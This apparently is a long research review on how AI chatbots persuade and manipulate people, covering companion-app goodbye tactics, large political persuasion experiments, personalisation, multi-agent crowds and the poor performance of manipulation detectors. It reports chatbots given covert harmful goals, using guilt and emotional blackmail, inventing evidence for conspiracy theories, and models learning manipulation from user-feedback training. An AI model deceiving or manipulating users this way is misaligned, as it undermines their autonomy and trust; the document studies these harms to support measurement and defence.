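- **Feeling understood.** This declined over the month in the British trial, but rose over three weeks with both the sycophantic and the neutral chatbot in the American one. The trials used different models and topics, and either could be the reason.
- **Heavy use.** Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran a four-week trial with 981 people. The types of chatbot use they assigned had no significant effect, according to the summary in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), but people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it. Lonely people may simply use chatbots more.
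- **Giving it up.** Kraut and Yang (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either 14 days or one. The longer break made people slightly less lonely, and they saw more people in person.

The last result is the best evidence that chatbots can displace human company, because the people who stopped were chosen at random. But it isn't evidence of manipulation, since 84.4% of participants mostly used AI for productivity. It also doesn't contradict the British trial, which mainly compared warmer chatbots with colder ones and so would tend to miss a harm common to both.

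### Lists from closer to home

The classic persuasion lists leave out relationship tactics, but other lists cover them. David Buss and colleagues catalogued how couples influence each other. In the 1980s, a domestic-abuse programme in Duluth, Minnesota, drew up a "power and control wheel" that includes isolation, emotional abuse and threats. Writers on coercive control, in which one partner comes to dominate the other's daily life, treat the whole pattern as the abuse, not just its worst incidents.

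Little of this has reached AI research. The nearest dataset is *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which has 4,000 short film dialogues labelled with 11 techniques, including playing the victim, shaming, feigning innocence and brandishing anger. The researchers credit their categories to *In Sheep's Clothing*, George Simon's book about dealing with manipulative people. They cite a study of psychological abuse between partners only as evidence of harm, so any overlap with inventories of coercive control does not show that the categories came from them.

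MentalManip also labels five weaknesses in the victim, such as low self-esteem and dependency, which most of the AI lists lack. But it treats dependency as something the victim already has. A companion chatbot could create dependency and then exploit it, and MentalManip's dialogues, which average six or seven lines, are too short to show that. Its 11 techniques don't include isolating someone from other people. One of them, "persuasion or seduction", even covers using logical reasoning to lower someone's defences.

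Three annotators labelled each dialogue, and their agreement on whether it contained any manipulation had a kappa of 0.596. That is reasonable agreement for this subject, although screenwriters tend to make manipulation easier to notice than it is in real life.

A few AI lists do include relationship tactics, such as flattery in the 2024 map and dependency and emotional blackmail in CogManip. Yue and colleagues found that dependency and emotional blackmail were the tactics most strongly linked to a loss of independent judgement in the user. However, a model played the user, and the conversations lasted four turns, which is long enough to invite dependence but too short for it to develop.

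### Is attachment a harm?

A chatbot's warmth and memory also help people. Someone with a long illness doesn't have to explain it again every evening, and a shy person can rehearse a difficult conversation. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that AI companions relieve loneliness by making people feel heard. On this view, attachment is a benefit unless someone exploits it. People are attached to friends, therapists and pets, and it is normal to miss them. Kirk and colleagues similarly say that excitement fades in healthy long relationships while attachment deepens. In their trial, the largest group (45%) came to both like and want the chatbot more.

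Companies that run companion apps have a reason to exploit attachment, because their income from advertising, subscriptions and extra purchases depends on people staying. Kopp (2026), in *The Persuasion Pipeline*, a report for the campaign group Center for Digital Democracy, adds that a chatbot's memory can record which appeals worked on a particular user. Memory that saves someone from repeating a diagnosis could also store the fact that they always stay when the chatbot sounds lonely.

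This can happen without anyone at the company planning it, because developers often train models on people's ratings of single conversations, where relationship-seeking chatbots are most appealing. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three chatbots, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to.

The reply establishes a motive, which is a good reason to test these products but not proof that they exploit anyone. The goodbye audit only partly supports a link between that motive and manipulation. Flourish, the app with no manipulative replies, is run by a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras. But among the other five apps, Chai carried advertising and had the lowest rate of manipulative replies, while Replika had no advertising and more than twice Chai's rate. De Freitas and colleagues leave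 open whether the tactics came from training, developers' instructions or neither.

A more useful test is what the chatbot does when the user's interests conflict with the company's. The ordinary farewell in the first experiment included "I hope you have a calm and peaceful day", which is warm and lets the person leave. A chatbot can likewise remember that a user has a sister and suggest calling her.

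### What a relational item needs

To cover influence that grows over time, a list entry needs a time span, a pattern and a baseline for the user. Suppose someone tells a companion chatbot about 40 plans to see friends over three months. It encourages 30 of them and answers the other ten with "I'll be lonely without you". A rater shown one of those ten replies might reasonably call it affectionate. But if all ten came in the last month, after the user had begun to cut back, and the chatbot encouraged no plans that month, the replies look more like pressure.

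The baseline matters because the same behaviour can mean different things. Two people may each talk to a chatbot for two hours a day. One has done so since the first week and still sees friends every weekend. The other began with 20 minutes a day and has stopped mentioning friends. Only the second person's behaviour has changed, and that change may have an ordinary cause, such as a move to a new city.

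An item called "discourages other ties" could therefore have two parts. The first would be that, over at least eight weeks, when the user mentions plans with other people, the chatbot expresses hurt or offers itself instead more often than it encourages the plans. The second would be that the user has less contact with other people than before. A tester could check the first part with simulated users, but the second needs real people and preferably a comparison group whose chatbot lacks the behaviour, as in the British trial. Keeping the parts separate also distinguishes the chatbot's propensity to use the tactic from the tactic's efficacy.

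Such a check would also require a company to collect the information it would need to exploit users. To know a user's baseline, the company would have to record how lonely the person is, whom they see and how they react when the chatbot sounds hurt.

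## What makes machine persuasion work that no list of human techniques describes?

A chatbot can shift a stranger's political opinions in about nine minutes, while a companion chatbot may need weeks to build an attachment. In the largest experiments, chatbots shifted opinions most by citing many facts, a technique that none of the manipulation lists written for AI includes.

### The largest experiment

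In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in Britain discussed politics with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the position again. The 707 positions came from both the left and the right. The models ranged from some small enough to run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Participants could leave after two turns without losing their fee, but stayed for seven on average. The persuasive effect is the difference in final agreement between these people and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

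The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight instructions. One was simply to be as persuasive as possible. Six named a method: presenting facts and evidence, telling stories, showing that similar people agree, appealing to the user's moral values, drawing out the user's views before arguing (deep canvassing), or debating like a British politician. The last let the model mix all of these. The instruction about similar people borrows from Cialdini's work on social norms, which the researchers cite.

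Facts and evidence worked best, with an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction. Moral appeals and deep canvassing, both taken from research on human persuaders, did worse than the plain instruction. The table compares the gain from facts and evidence with other gains.

| What differed | Change in persuasive effect (points) |
| --- | --- |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 |
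| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | +2.9 with GPT-4o, +3.6 with GPT-4.5 |
| Picking the most promising of at least 12 draft replies | +2.3 for open models, +0.6 for models with their developers' own training |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 |
| Information about the user | +0.4 |
| Further training on about 9,000 persuasive conversations | +0.3, not significant |

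The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so the gap between them probably comes from OpenAI's later training. That gap is slightly larger than the 3.2 points the researchers predict from 100 times more computing power. A company or government therefore doesn't need the biggest model to persuade people. The researchers made a small open model about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o by picking among draft replies.

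### Counting the facts

The researchers call the number of checkable claims in a conversation its information density. They used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 claims, and its counts closely matched those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.87). Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. Density accounted for 44% of the explainable differences between all the conditions they tested, and 75% among models with their developers' own training. These percentages describe differences between average effects, not how much facts contributed to any one person's change of mind.

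A year later, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, setting AI systems against people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. The AI still beat them by 4.6 points. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54.

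The researchers then limited the AI to human speed and length. It went from making about 37 claims per conversation to 12, and it only tied with debaters who had practised against it for eight hours. The limit reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points. At 0.30 points per claim, making 25 fewer claims should have reduced it by 7.5, so later facts probably add less than earlier ones. The limit also changed the timing and length of replies, so it doesn't isolate the effect of claims. But when the researchers included the numbers of claims and words in the same statistical model, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion.

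Accuracy fell as the density of claims rose. In the 2025 experiments, fact-checking rated 81% of claims accurate overall. For the newer GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was instructed to use facts and 78% under the other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instruction moved people by 15.9 points and made 22.1 claims per conversation. Of those claims, 29.7% were inaccurate, or six or seven per conversation. The average was 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate, or about one per conversation.

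The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, more of its claims were false but it was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on the study, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that it is "not like lies are more compelling than truth".

### Does the advantage hold elsewhere?

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no significant difference in persuasiveness between language models and people (a standardised difference of 0.02). This seems to contradict the results above, but the search for studies ended in May 2025. Five of the 12 estimates used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven came from single written messages, where a model can't use its speed. Results also varied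 widely between studies. The meta-analysis is a fair summary of older models writing mostly short texts, but it provides little evidence about current chatbots in conversation.

One of the seven studies, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), did involve conversation and paid persuaders. People took a ten-question quiz while another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders for successful persuasion. Quiz takers followed Claude 67.5% of the time and people 59.9% of the time. The gap was wider for wrong answers (45.7% against 35.4%), though most quiz takers resisted those.

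Claude's lead began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point per question, mainly when it argued for wrong answers. After quiz takers confidently rejected a wrong answer from Claude, they followed its later advice less often. A second model, DeepSeek v3, wasn't significantly better than people overall. Liu and colleagues suggest that words of total certainty, such as "completely", helped Claude. That can't be the whole explanation, because the AI in the 2026 contest with debaters used fewer such words than its human rivals.

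Elections are a harder test, because many voters have already made up their minds. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for a leading candidate in the American, Canadian and Polish elections. The chatbots shifted people's preferences more than video advertisements usually do. About a third of the effect remained after more than a month, according to a summary of the experiments. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may not apply to a real campaign.

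In the 2026 study, people also gave Save the Children about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus after a chat with an AI than after a chat with professional fundraisers. Five to ten months after the political conversations, however, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

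All these people had agreed to a conversation that someone else had arranged. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 Americans a general-purpose chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, some of the chatbots began arguing against their users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's by 0.36. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, these shifts would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points.

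The main obstacle was that the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home screen, 40% of people in the stealth group never saw it mentioned. The persuasion was also mild, since the chatbot was supposed to raise the subject only in passing and at most once per relevant session. In an earlier part of the study, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. A version slanted in favour of social media moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. A company might therefore have more influence by slanting answers to questions people already ask than by bringing up a new subject.

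### Does knowing the person help?

The evidence is mixed on whether AI persuades better by tailoring arguments to each person, as many people expect. The most favourable evidence comes from *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024). Across seven small studies with 1,788 people in total, messages that ChatGPT had matched to someone's psychological profile were more influential than unmatched ones. In one study, more extraverted people tended to prefer an iPhone advertisement written for extraverts. But several of the studies asked people which message they found more effective, and someone can prefer an advertisement without wanting the phone.

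In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found that political messages GPT-4 wrote using data about each reader were no more persuasive than generic ones. In a later reply to critics, they agreed that this doesn't prove personalisation can't work, since they had tested one model and one way of prompting it.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, seemed to find a large benefit in live debates. Each of 900 participants debated a person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes, and some opponents knew the participant's age, gender, education and politics. Compared with debating an ordinary person, the odds of agreeing more with the opponent were 81.2% higher against GPT-4 with personal information and 21.9% higher against GPT-4 without it. The benefit of the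 information itself is the ratio of the two:

1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49

That is an increase in the odds of about 49%. The paper originally called this difference significant (P = 0.04), but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) reported a calculation error. The correct figure is P = 0.07, and the plausible range runs from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase. The experiment is therefore compatible with a large benefit or none, so it does not prove that personalisation works.

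The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues produced a much more precise estimate for political conversations. They tested three methods of personalisation, all using people's stated reasons for their views and two also using up to nine further facts about them. The average gain was 0.43 points, with a plausible range from 0.22 to 0.64. Personalisation may matter more for consumer products, where tastes differ, than for policies, where the same facts can persuade many people. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one of two studies, but appeals written for the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones in both.

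These comparisons test the value of a profile but not whether fitting an argument to a person matters, because even a chatbot with no profile responds to what the person types.

### Influence that comes from the system

A rater can't point to a sentence that shows any of the properties in this table. Speed and recall, for example, are properties of the system.

| Property | What experiments support | Mostly argument so far |
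| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast recall of many facts | AI loses its lead over coached debaters at human speed and length | Why a larger number of facts persuades |
| Answers to each objection | Conversation usually beats a single message | That the fit of the answers causes the gain |
| Memory | Some effects on how people seek advice and share information | That remembering what worked makes persuasion stronger |
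| Cheap testing of variants | Picking the best draft reply adds up to 2.3 points | What a company could gain by testing on millions of users |
| Training that rewards approval | Models can learn to manipulate people for good ratings | How often this happens in commercial products |
| Many agents together | People agree more after seeing another agent give way | That coordinated groups of agents could move public opinion |

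A chatbot can ask why someone disagrees and answer each objection, whereas the writer of a leaflet has to guess what the objections will be. This may explain why conversations persuaded people more than written messages did in the 2025 experiments. But conversations also last longer and contain more facts, and no participants received the same facts without the tailored replies. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that interactive messages weren't clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

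**Memory.** *MERIT* (2026) describes an insurance-selling system that records how well logical, emotional and other strategies have worked on each customer profile, and what concessions they involved. No human salesperson could keep such detailed notes on every customer, but a design alone isn't evidence that the system persuades people better. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for five days. How close people felt to it depended more on repeated use than on whether it remembered them. The study didn't test whether memory helps a chatbot change someone's mind.

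Advertisers have long tested slogans on groups and then printed the winner, but a chatbot can choose each reply for the person it is talking to. In the 2025 experiments, a second model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations predicted, at every turn, which of 12 or 20 draft replies would shift the user's opinion most, and the chatbot sent that one. Each reply therefore drew on more experience than a canvasser could gain in a lifetime. A rater who reads the transcript sees only the chosen drafts, which may contain nothing objectionable.

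Carroll and colleagues argued in 2023 that training a model to win human approval gives it an incentive to do so by any available means, including manipulation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) supports this argument with experiments in which models trained on user feedback learned manipulative strategies for getting good ratings. Standard tests could miss these strategies.

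Companies collect this kind of feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training with "Love" reactions from users of Meta's chatbot. The researchers noticed that the signal sometimes penalised proper refusals, since users rarely give a refusal a "Love" reaction. They combined the signal with separate scores for helpfulness and safety, which should reduce the problem, but a safety score can only penalise manipulation that it detects.

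An operator who runs several agents can put a crowd in the conversation that a single chatbot could only mention. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), participants listened to a persuasive agent alongside a second agent in the same position as them. People's attitudes changed more when the second agent changed its stated view than when it didn't, but simply adding agents wasn't enough.

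Researchers have also begun to vary the size of the crowd. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) placed one person in a group chat with three agents, which either all disagreed with the person or switched sides one by one. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) raised the share of agents in a group from none to 75%. That study had only 127 human participants, six of them in the 75% condition, and their task was to agree on a shared description. These conditions differ greatly from a political debate in which thousands of agents pose as voters.

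### Rational persuasion, only faster?

If chatbots persuade mainly with facts, they are arguably doing what rational persuasion requires, only faster than people can. This is partly right, because a user who learns ten relevant truths in a minute is better off than one who learns two. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, people answered 70.2% of questions correctly on their own and 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer.

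The defence fails when the claims are false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a version of GPT-4o without safeguards argued for or against it. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. In fact-checking, 91% of the theories were rated false. People also thought the model's arguments were stronger when it promoted the theory, although 26.5% of its claims were plainly false in that case, compared with 11.8% when it argued against.

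The standard GPT-4o was about as effective at raising belief in the theory as at lowering it. Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when the researchers told them to promote the theory and allowed them to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points. After a second conversation that rebutted the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start.

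People also can't protect themselves by noticing falsehoods as they go. In the 2026 contest with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the persuader had made things up. People felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

Removing falsehoods makes a model less able to mislead people but doesn't prevent it. When Costello and colleagues told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, plainly false claims in favour of the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. Belief in the theories rose by 4.6 points instead of 11.9, while arguments against them worked about as well as before. Some of that reduction came from conversations in which the model ended up arguing against the theory. In the rest, the effect was still 64% of its earlier size. The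 model could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context that explained them. This is card stacking, the nearest of the 1937 devices, in the broad sense that the Lees gave it.

A large number of facts also looks like better evidence than it is. If a chatbot can produce dozens of facts for either side, producing them for one side is hardly better evidence than a paid endorser's approval. The listener needs to know what the chatbot would have said if it had been told to argue the opposite. Argyle makes a similar point about democracy in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, where following the better argument works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions.

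Telling people that a chatbot is meant to persuade them gives them a reason to discount what it selects. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling them cut the average change in attitude from about 13 points to 6.3, and people argued back more. But it is only a partial defence. The voters in Lin and colleagues' study knew the chatbot's purpose, and their views still shifted. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, a warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered the share of people choosing sponsored books by only 5.7 percentage points, which wasn't significant.

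Omission is easier to test in a chatbot than in a human propagandist. A tester can have the same model argue opposite sides to the same simulated user in two separate conversations, then list the true and relevant facts that appear in only one of them.

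## Do the techniques found in a conversation predict whether the person was moved?

To check whether conversations with more techniques change more minds, researchers can have raters mark the techniques in a chatbot's replies and ask users for their opinions before and after the chat. Three research teams published relevant experiments in 2026 and found little connection, but that doesn't prove the techniques have no effect.

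### Nine experiments at Google DeepMind

The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues covered public policy, personal finance and health, each in Britain, the United States and India. People rated their view from 0 to 100, then either talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns or read the one-sided cards.

In the policy experiments, people considered questions such as whether the American government should stop funding public broadcasters. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they compared two supplements, such as a fast sleeping tablet that leaves 30% of users groggy and a slower one with few side effects. Afterwards they gave their view again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus to donate, invest or buy. People learned only at the end that the charities,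 funds and supplements were all fictitious.

In the table, "strengthened" is the share of people who moved at least half of the remaining distance, out of those who were neutral or already leaned the way the chatbot or cards were pushing. "Switched" is the share who crossed the midpoint, out of those who leaned the other way.

| Outcome | Cards | Chatbot with a covert goal | Same, and told to use manipulative cues |
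| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: switched | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: switched | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: switched | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The researchers compared the two chatbots on two measures of belief and two of action in each subject area, making 12 comparisons. Nine of the differences were not significant, including all six for action. The chatbot told to use cues moved significantly more people on the other three measures, which were strengthened views in finance and both belief measures in health.

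In the policy experiments, 30.3% of one chatbot's replies and 8.8% of the other's contained a cue, but none of the four outcomes differed significantly. The researchers counted cues only in these experiments because they had validated their LLM judge only on policy conversations. So nobody knows how many cues people saw in the experiments where the instruction did make a difference.

Something other than cues may explain the health results. On a five-point scale, people rated the covert-goal chatbot's knowledge at 2.78 and the cue-using chatbot's at 3.32. The covert-goal version also did worse than the cards at strengthening views, so its conversation may have been poor. The researchers had also told it not to invent information or deceive anyone.

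The policy result is also uncertain, because only about 500 people in each chatbot group could have switched sides. The true effect of the cue instruction could be anything from roughly three percentage points fewer switches to nine more. Counting switches is also a crude measure, since it includes a move from 49 to 51 but not one from 10 to 49.

The covert-goal chatbot also used some cues without being told to. If cues fell independently across replies, the share of five-reply conversations with at least one would be:

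without the instruction: 1 − (1 − 0.088)^5 ≈ 37%

with the instruction: 1 − (1 − 0.303)^5 ≈ 84%

Cues probably cluster in some conversations, so these figures are rough. But they suggest that many people in the comparison group also saw a cue, which makes any effect harder to detect.

Belief and action didn't always change together either. Indian participants were less likely than British or American ones to strengthen their views on policy and health, but more likely to sign up for something or give up money. These figures combine all three conditions, including the cards, so they don't show that Indians respond differently to manipulation.

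### Fear, guilt and people who resist

Akbulut and colleagues also examined which cues were associated with belief change in the policy conversations. People who heard appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their beliefs. Othering, and raising doubts about the people and institutions around the user, were associated with more belief change. No cue was significantly associated with action.

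In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, King (2026) says that some tactics "may be more likely to result in harmful outcomes" and calls for more research. The evidence for even this cautious claim is weak because the researchers assigned people to chatbots at random but let the chatbot choose its cues within each conversation.

A chatbot may press harder on people who resist. Suppose it talks to 100 persuadable people and 100 stubborn ones. Without an appeal to fear, 60% of the persuadable people and 20% of the stubborn ones change their minds, and the appeal adds ten percentage points in each group. The chatbot uses it on 20 of the persuadable people and 60 of the stubborn ones:

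with the appeal: (20 × 0.70 + 60 × 0.30) / 80 = 32 / 80 = 40%

without it: (80 × 0.60 + 40 × 0.20) / 120 = 56 / 120 ≈ 47%

The appeal looks counterproductive, although it worked in both groups.

The topic of a conversation could make a technique look effective even if it did nothing. For example, a chatbot arguing against public funding for broadcasters has an obvious reason to question the media, which counts as raising doubts about the user's surroundings. If people were also easier to persuade on that topic than on others, this technique would appear more often in conversations where people were moved, even if it didn't help persuade them.

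### Detecting tactics and predicting beliefs

*The Hidden Puppet Master* tested existing detectors on conversations with 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Each person chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related belief from 0 to 100. They then talked with GPT-4o for five to ten turns and rated the belief again. Four versions of the chatbot had a hidden goal, either harmful or helpful, and pursued it with or without using personal information. Two neutral versions had none.

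People's ratings changed by about 16 points on average, some up and some down, and the median change was close to zero. The odds of moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when the chatbot had a harmful goal.

The researchers then had GPT-4o score every conversation with prompts from four earlier projects on manipulation, deception and persuasion. This produced nine scores, which they compared with the size of each person's belief change, regardless of direction. Eight of the nine correlations were effectively zero, between −0.049 and 0.039.

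The ninth correlation, 0.137, was for a rating of how persuasive the conversation was overall. The same project's check for unethical strategies had a correlation of only −0.023. The overall rating was therefore a better predictor than the check for particular tactics, but a correlation of 0.137 accounts for only about 2% of the variation between people (0.137² ≈ 0.019).

The researchers also asked four language models to predict each person's final rating directly. The predicted and actual changes had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46. Adding the person's demographics and personality scores made little consistent difference. The researchers conclude that "conversation content alone carries meaningful signal" about belief change.

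The models also saw each person's starting rating, so "alone" is wrong. Someone who starts at 90 can rise by at most ten points but fall by 90, so the starting rating itself helps predict the change. The models also had to predict the direction of the change, whereas most of the detector results concern only its size, so the two sets of correlations are not directly comparable. The paper gives one detector result that takes direction into account, a correlation of 0.095 for the overall persuasiveness rating, which is still much lower than the models' correlations.

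The predictions were also poor in absolute terms. GPT-4o was off by 14.3 points on average and Llama 3.1 by 16.6, compared with 15.7 for guessing "no change" for everyone. All four models are old by late-2026 standards, so newer ones may do better.

A model given the whole conversation can also use the user's replies. If someone writes "You've convinced me", the model can predict a change of view without identifying which technique caused it. This could help a company notice that its chatbot is changing people's minds, but it wouldn't help the company decide which techniques to ban.

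The link between manipulation and influence looks far stronger when no real person is involved. In the simulated conversations of Yue and colleagues, a model's total manipulation score correlated at −0.89 with the user's resistance. But part of that link was built in, because the user was played by a language model whose instructions gave it a 30–60% chance of wavering whenever the chatbot targeted its weaknesses.

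The same judge also assigned both scores, so one impression of a dialogue could affect both. The correlation used 65 averages of 200 dialogues each, which removed most of the variation between individual dialogues. When people scored a sample of the dialogues, their manipulation totals correlated with the judge's at only 0.459.

### The same chatbot with its tactics on display

Smith and colleagues tested their warnings on Americans who asked a chatbot for advice and exchanged seven to ten messages with it. The chatbot, based on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had a harmful hidden goal, such as steering someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. About half the participants saw the warnings, which started after the third reply.

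People without the warnings moved 15.30 points towards the chatbot's goal and people with them moved 3.30, a reduction of 78%.

The 12-point gap is more reliable than the percentage. People chose from topics on which they had given their lowest ratings, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when someone answers again. If this raised both groups' ratings by two points, the gap would stay the same, but the warnings would have removed about 90% of the chatbot's influence.

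Both groups talked to a chatbot with the same instructions and the same list of tactics, yet one group moved more than four times as far. What people knew about the chatbot mattered, and a list of its tactics doesn't show this. However, the two groups may not have received identical tactics. The researchers had told the chatbot to back off when someone resisted, so warned users who argued may have had a gentler conversation. Some warned users may also have been reluctant to admit that a chatbot they knew to be manipulative had changed their minds.

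The team sorted all 1,927 messages from the warned users by type of response. Users went along with the chatbot in about 40% of the messages and disputed what it said in 28%, but challenged its motives in fewer than 5%. Those who went along more often tended to move further towards the chatbot's goal (r = 0.28), and those who expressed disbelief, discomfort or anger more often tended to move less (r = −0.22).

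Both correlations are stronger than those for any of the nine detector scores in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. The studies differ too much for an exact comparison, but the user's side of a transcript may be a better guide to influence than the chatbot's. The results don't prove that arguing back protects anyone, because people who are hard to persuade probably argue more.

### How much can bad labels hide?

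Smith and colleagues first tried to identify the chatbot's tactics and goals from its text. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies, and their agreement (kappa) was between 0.352 and 0.486. A language-model classifier's agreement with them was only 0.010 to 0.106, hardly better than chance.

The researchers gave up on the classifier and had the chatbot choose its tactic and goal before writing each reply, then showed those choices to users. The 78% reduction therefore depended on information that someone monitoring another company's chatbot wouldn't have. The plan is also an imperfect label for the reply, since a chatbot can plan to flatter someone and then write a sentence nobody would recognise as flattery.

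The users' replies were much easier to label. Three coders reached an agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) of 0.82, although they had practised on 30 conversations and revised their definitions beforehand.

Unreliable labels can hide a real relationship. Under a standard formula, the correlation researchers observe is the true one multiplied by the square root of the label's reliability. Agreement between raters is only a rough substitute for reliability, but it gives an idea of the problem. Suppose the true correlation between tactics and belief change is 0.30:

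with the agreement of PUPPET's annotators on tactics (0.47): 0.30 × √0.47 ≈ 0.21

with the best figure for the failed classifier (0.106): 0.30 × √0.106 ≈ 0.10

The near-zero correlations in the detector test may therefore say as much about the detectors as about the tactics.

On clear examples, the judge used by Akbulut and colleagues found 93.8% of the cues present, and 92.8% of the cues it flagged were real. On harder examples, people confirmed only about 70% of its flags. Its mistakes could distort the results for individual cues, but not the comparison between the two chatbots' effects, which used only the participants' answers and actions.

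### Choosing the technique at random

To find out whether appeals to fear work, researchers need to decide at random who receives one. *The Hidden Puppet Master* partly did this. On each turn, its software drew three tactics at random, and the chatbot could use one of them or none. Because the draw didn't depend on how the user was reacting, comparing people by the tactics offered, rather than those used, would avoid the bias that arises if the chatbot presses harder on stubborn people.

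A cleaner design would add a single appeal to an otherwise identical reply. De Freitas and colleagues came close to this by randomly varying how a companion chatbot responded to a goodbye. Some tactics kept people chatting much longer, so individual techniques can have a clear effect, at least on small, immediate decisions.

An experiment on beliefs would need more people. Changes in belief in *The Hidden Puppet Master* had a standard deviation of about 22 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point effect, each version of the chatbot would need about:

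2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 22² / 3² ≈ 843 people

Testing all eight cues on the DeepMind list against a plain version would take about 7,600 people, fewer than took part in the DeepMind experiments.

The researchers should also ask people again a month later, because all three teams measured beliefs right after the chat and would have missed later changes. Fear may wear off overnight, while doubts about the news could grow or lead someone to rely more on the chatbot.

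### Manipulation that fails

Suppose a bank's chatbot falsely tells 1,000 customers that a fee will double tomorrow unless they upgrade their account, and 990 of them ignore it. A measure of the chatbot's effect would count only the 10 customers it influenced, but the chatbot lied to all 1,000. The other 990 would have good reason to complain even though they lost nothing.

This is the process harm that Akbulut and colleagues want their cue counts to measure. They also hoped the counts might predict, before a model's release, how it would affect people. Their results give little support for this, but they don't weaken the moral argument.

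The moral argument supports counting manipulation rather than cues. Some of the cue definitions also cover honest warnings, and only false or unfair warnings wrong the listener. A count also gives every cue the same weight, so "Your family would be disappointed" counts as much as an invented cancer risk, which is much worse. To measure the wrong done to users, a company would have to judge how serious each case was, and raters would probably disagree about that too.

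Counting cues is also practical, because a developer can run the same test conversations on every new version of a model without recruiting thousands of people. Ethics limits what experiments on people can measure, since researchers can't let someone lose their savings to test how persuasive a chatbot is. If the share of replies with cues rose from 2% to 20% between versions, the developer would have good reason to investigate, even without knowing the effect on users.

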